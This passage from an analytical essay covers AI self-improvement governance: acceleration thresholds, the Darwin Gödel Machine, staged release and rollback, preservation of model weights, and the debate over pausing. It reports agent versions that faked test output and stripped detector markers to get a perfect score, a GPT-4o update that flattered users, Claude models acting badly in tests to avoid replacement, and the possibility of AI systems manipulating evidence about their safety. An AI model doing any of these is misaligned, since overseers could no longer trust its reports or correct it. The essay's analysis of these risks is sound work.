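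On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amended prospectus for the company's share sale. Anthropic based the declaration on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the declaration is about where the research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model.

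Counting expectations is sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might recognise a significant acceleration too late, and in November it added that this had already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly concludes that the models of 15 July may already have crossed the threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The drawback of counting expectations is that readers have to trust the forecast, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

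The threshold also measures only the speed of change, so a model whose values shifted while its scores rose at the usual rate would not trigger it. Anthropic's plans for the threshold partly fill this gap. They include tests of Claude's behaviour and tendencies, ambitious security research, and a complete record of important development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. The search could catch a fault that nobody had predicted if it left unusual traces. It is less likely to catch a fault that the monitoring systems share, and Anthropic recommends that developers at this stage allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

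### A program that edits its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues describe a system they built that changes itself without a person choosing each change. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests.

Their system is a coding agent, a language model inside a program that gives it tools and instructions for fixing software. The language model stays the same throughout, and the agent edits the program around it. Each round has four steps:

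1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. A language model reads the parent's records from failed tasks and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it still runs and can still edit code.

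The first version solved 20% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50%. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system made modest changes, such as improving its tools for viewing and editing files, or generating several solutions and choosing among them. The language model stayed fixed, so the system had little chance of acquiring concepts that its first version lacked. This made the redesign far milder than the one in the running case.

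The system still produced surprises. Some versions wrote text that looked like the output of a testing tool they had never run. When the researchers set the system to work on this problem, one version earned a perfect score without fixing it, by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. People discovered this by reading the records.

The archive makes changes to the code reversible, since anyone can run an old version again or start a new line of descendants from it. It does not reverse anything a version has done outside its test environment, which is one reason the researchers kept the system isolated. It also does not show which ancestor was the last one without a fault. If a fault raises test scores, it can pass to many descendants before anybody looks for it. The researchers protected the archive from the agent by putting the rules for choosing parents and keeping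 versions outside the code it could edit. An agent that controlled its own archive could delete the old versions needed to undo a change.

### Releasing in stages and going back

Developers of large models often release them gradually. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps gave people time to study how others might misuse each size before the next came out.

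Staged release helps with outcomes that depend on how many people use a model, or on uses its developer never imagined, if those outcomes appear early and on a small scale. It does little about effects that appear only at full scale or after years. It also starts too late to catch problems inside the company, where staff use new models before the public does. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

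If a release goes wrong, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can restore the old version. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began the rollback three days after the release.

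The reversal was quick because users noticed the fault, OpenAI wanted to correct it, the old model was still available, and the new model had no say in the decision. A change in values could be much harder to spot. Suppose an update didn't change how a model talked to users but made it slightly biased when it helped to train other models. Users would see nothing wrong, and the model might have helped to build its successor by the time anyone discovered the bias. Restoring the old version would then leave the successor in place. Anthropic similarly warns in its policy that AI systems used widely inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

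A developer cannot roll back a model after publishing its weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Other people then have copies that the developer cannot recall.

### Retired models and written guidance

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and the models might have interests of their own. In tests, some Claude models had also acted badly to avoid being replaced, and a model that expects its weights to be kept may have less reason to do so.

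If a company keeps a retired model's weights, it can later recover something valuable in the model that nobody knew about when the company retired it. Researchers can also use the old model to evaluate its successor, as an agent could consult a stored copy of itself. But the old model may be unable to evaluate a successor that uses new concepts, and it will not flag a fault that both models share.

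AI developers write guidance for situations that nobody has tested. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to keep a very strong default of behaving in conventional, expected ways, even when its own moral reasoning leads to a different conclusion. If that reasoning seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. It should be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, since just before such an action is usually the best time to stop and ask a human. When it helps to develop other models, it should follow its principals' intentions, without steering the new model towards its own views or trying to preserve its own traits.

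This resembles the pessimistic learning agent that defers to a mentor, but Anthropic has no theorem showing that Claude will defer. The guidance is most useful when a model can recognize that a situation is unusual and has a conventional response available. A model that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one will not apply it, and there may be no convention to follow when designing a new kind of successor. The guidance also has to keep its meaning through each round of training. A later model could recite it exactly but apply "destructive" or "conventional" to different things, and testing its recall of the text would not reveal the change.

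### Whether to stop

All these practices let development continue, and some critics think it should not. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before those models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026.

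Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to work on protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and to bring the benefits of AI to the public. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry. It commits to the stricter measures only if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

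Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The old text even included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He described the text fairly, but this also means that the old policy offered less protection than a binding commitment would have. Unlike Ulysses, whose sailors would not untie him, Anthropic could release itself, and the pressure to do so was likely to be greatest when a pause would hurt it most. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider safety commitments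 from any AI company worthless.

The case for stopping has grown stronger with the evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI's ability to build the next generation of AI could, if left unchecked, "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, such as a shortage of computing power or data. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz thinks progress this fast would probably kill everyone, and says governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop. On this view, developers should not wait for proof of danger, because they may recognise an acceleration only afterwards, and the proof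 could come too late to reverse the result.

The running case helps to locate the disagreement. Let its numbers now stand for the value to everyone of building a much more capable successor, with the undescribed outcome worth −50 on average. If nobody builds it, the result is worth 50. If a careful developer builds it first, the result is worth 42. A careless rival has a 0.30 chance of the undescribed outcome instead of 0.20, so its version is worth only 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × (−50) = 30.5. If k is the chance that the rivals stop when the careful developer does, then:

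Stop = 50 × k + 30.5 × (1 − k)

Stopping is better than continuing only if k is above about 0.59. But if the rivals are just as careful, their version is also worth 42, and stopping is better for any k above zero. The developers' case therefore holds only if they are considerably safer than their competitors, which is hard for a company to judge about itself. The calculation also assumes that continuing keeps the rivals from building their version. If they build it anyway, much of the benefit of staying ahead disappears, particularly if they learn from the leader's results. Anthropic said it made the redactions because its methods could speed up other developers.

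The two sides agree more about a pause that binds everyone. Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down in his September essay, and Anthropic writes in its policy that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. Critics doubt how much these statements matter while the company keeps developing AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, and to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

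A joint pause would also need inspectors who could tell whether a company had stopped. METR came closer to that role than any earlier outside group, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish and withdrew the check on how Anthropic was using its computing power. An inspector would need that information to distinguish a company that had switched to safety research from one still building its next model.
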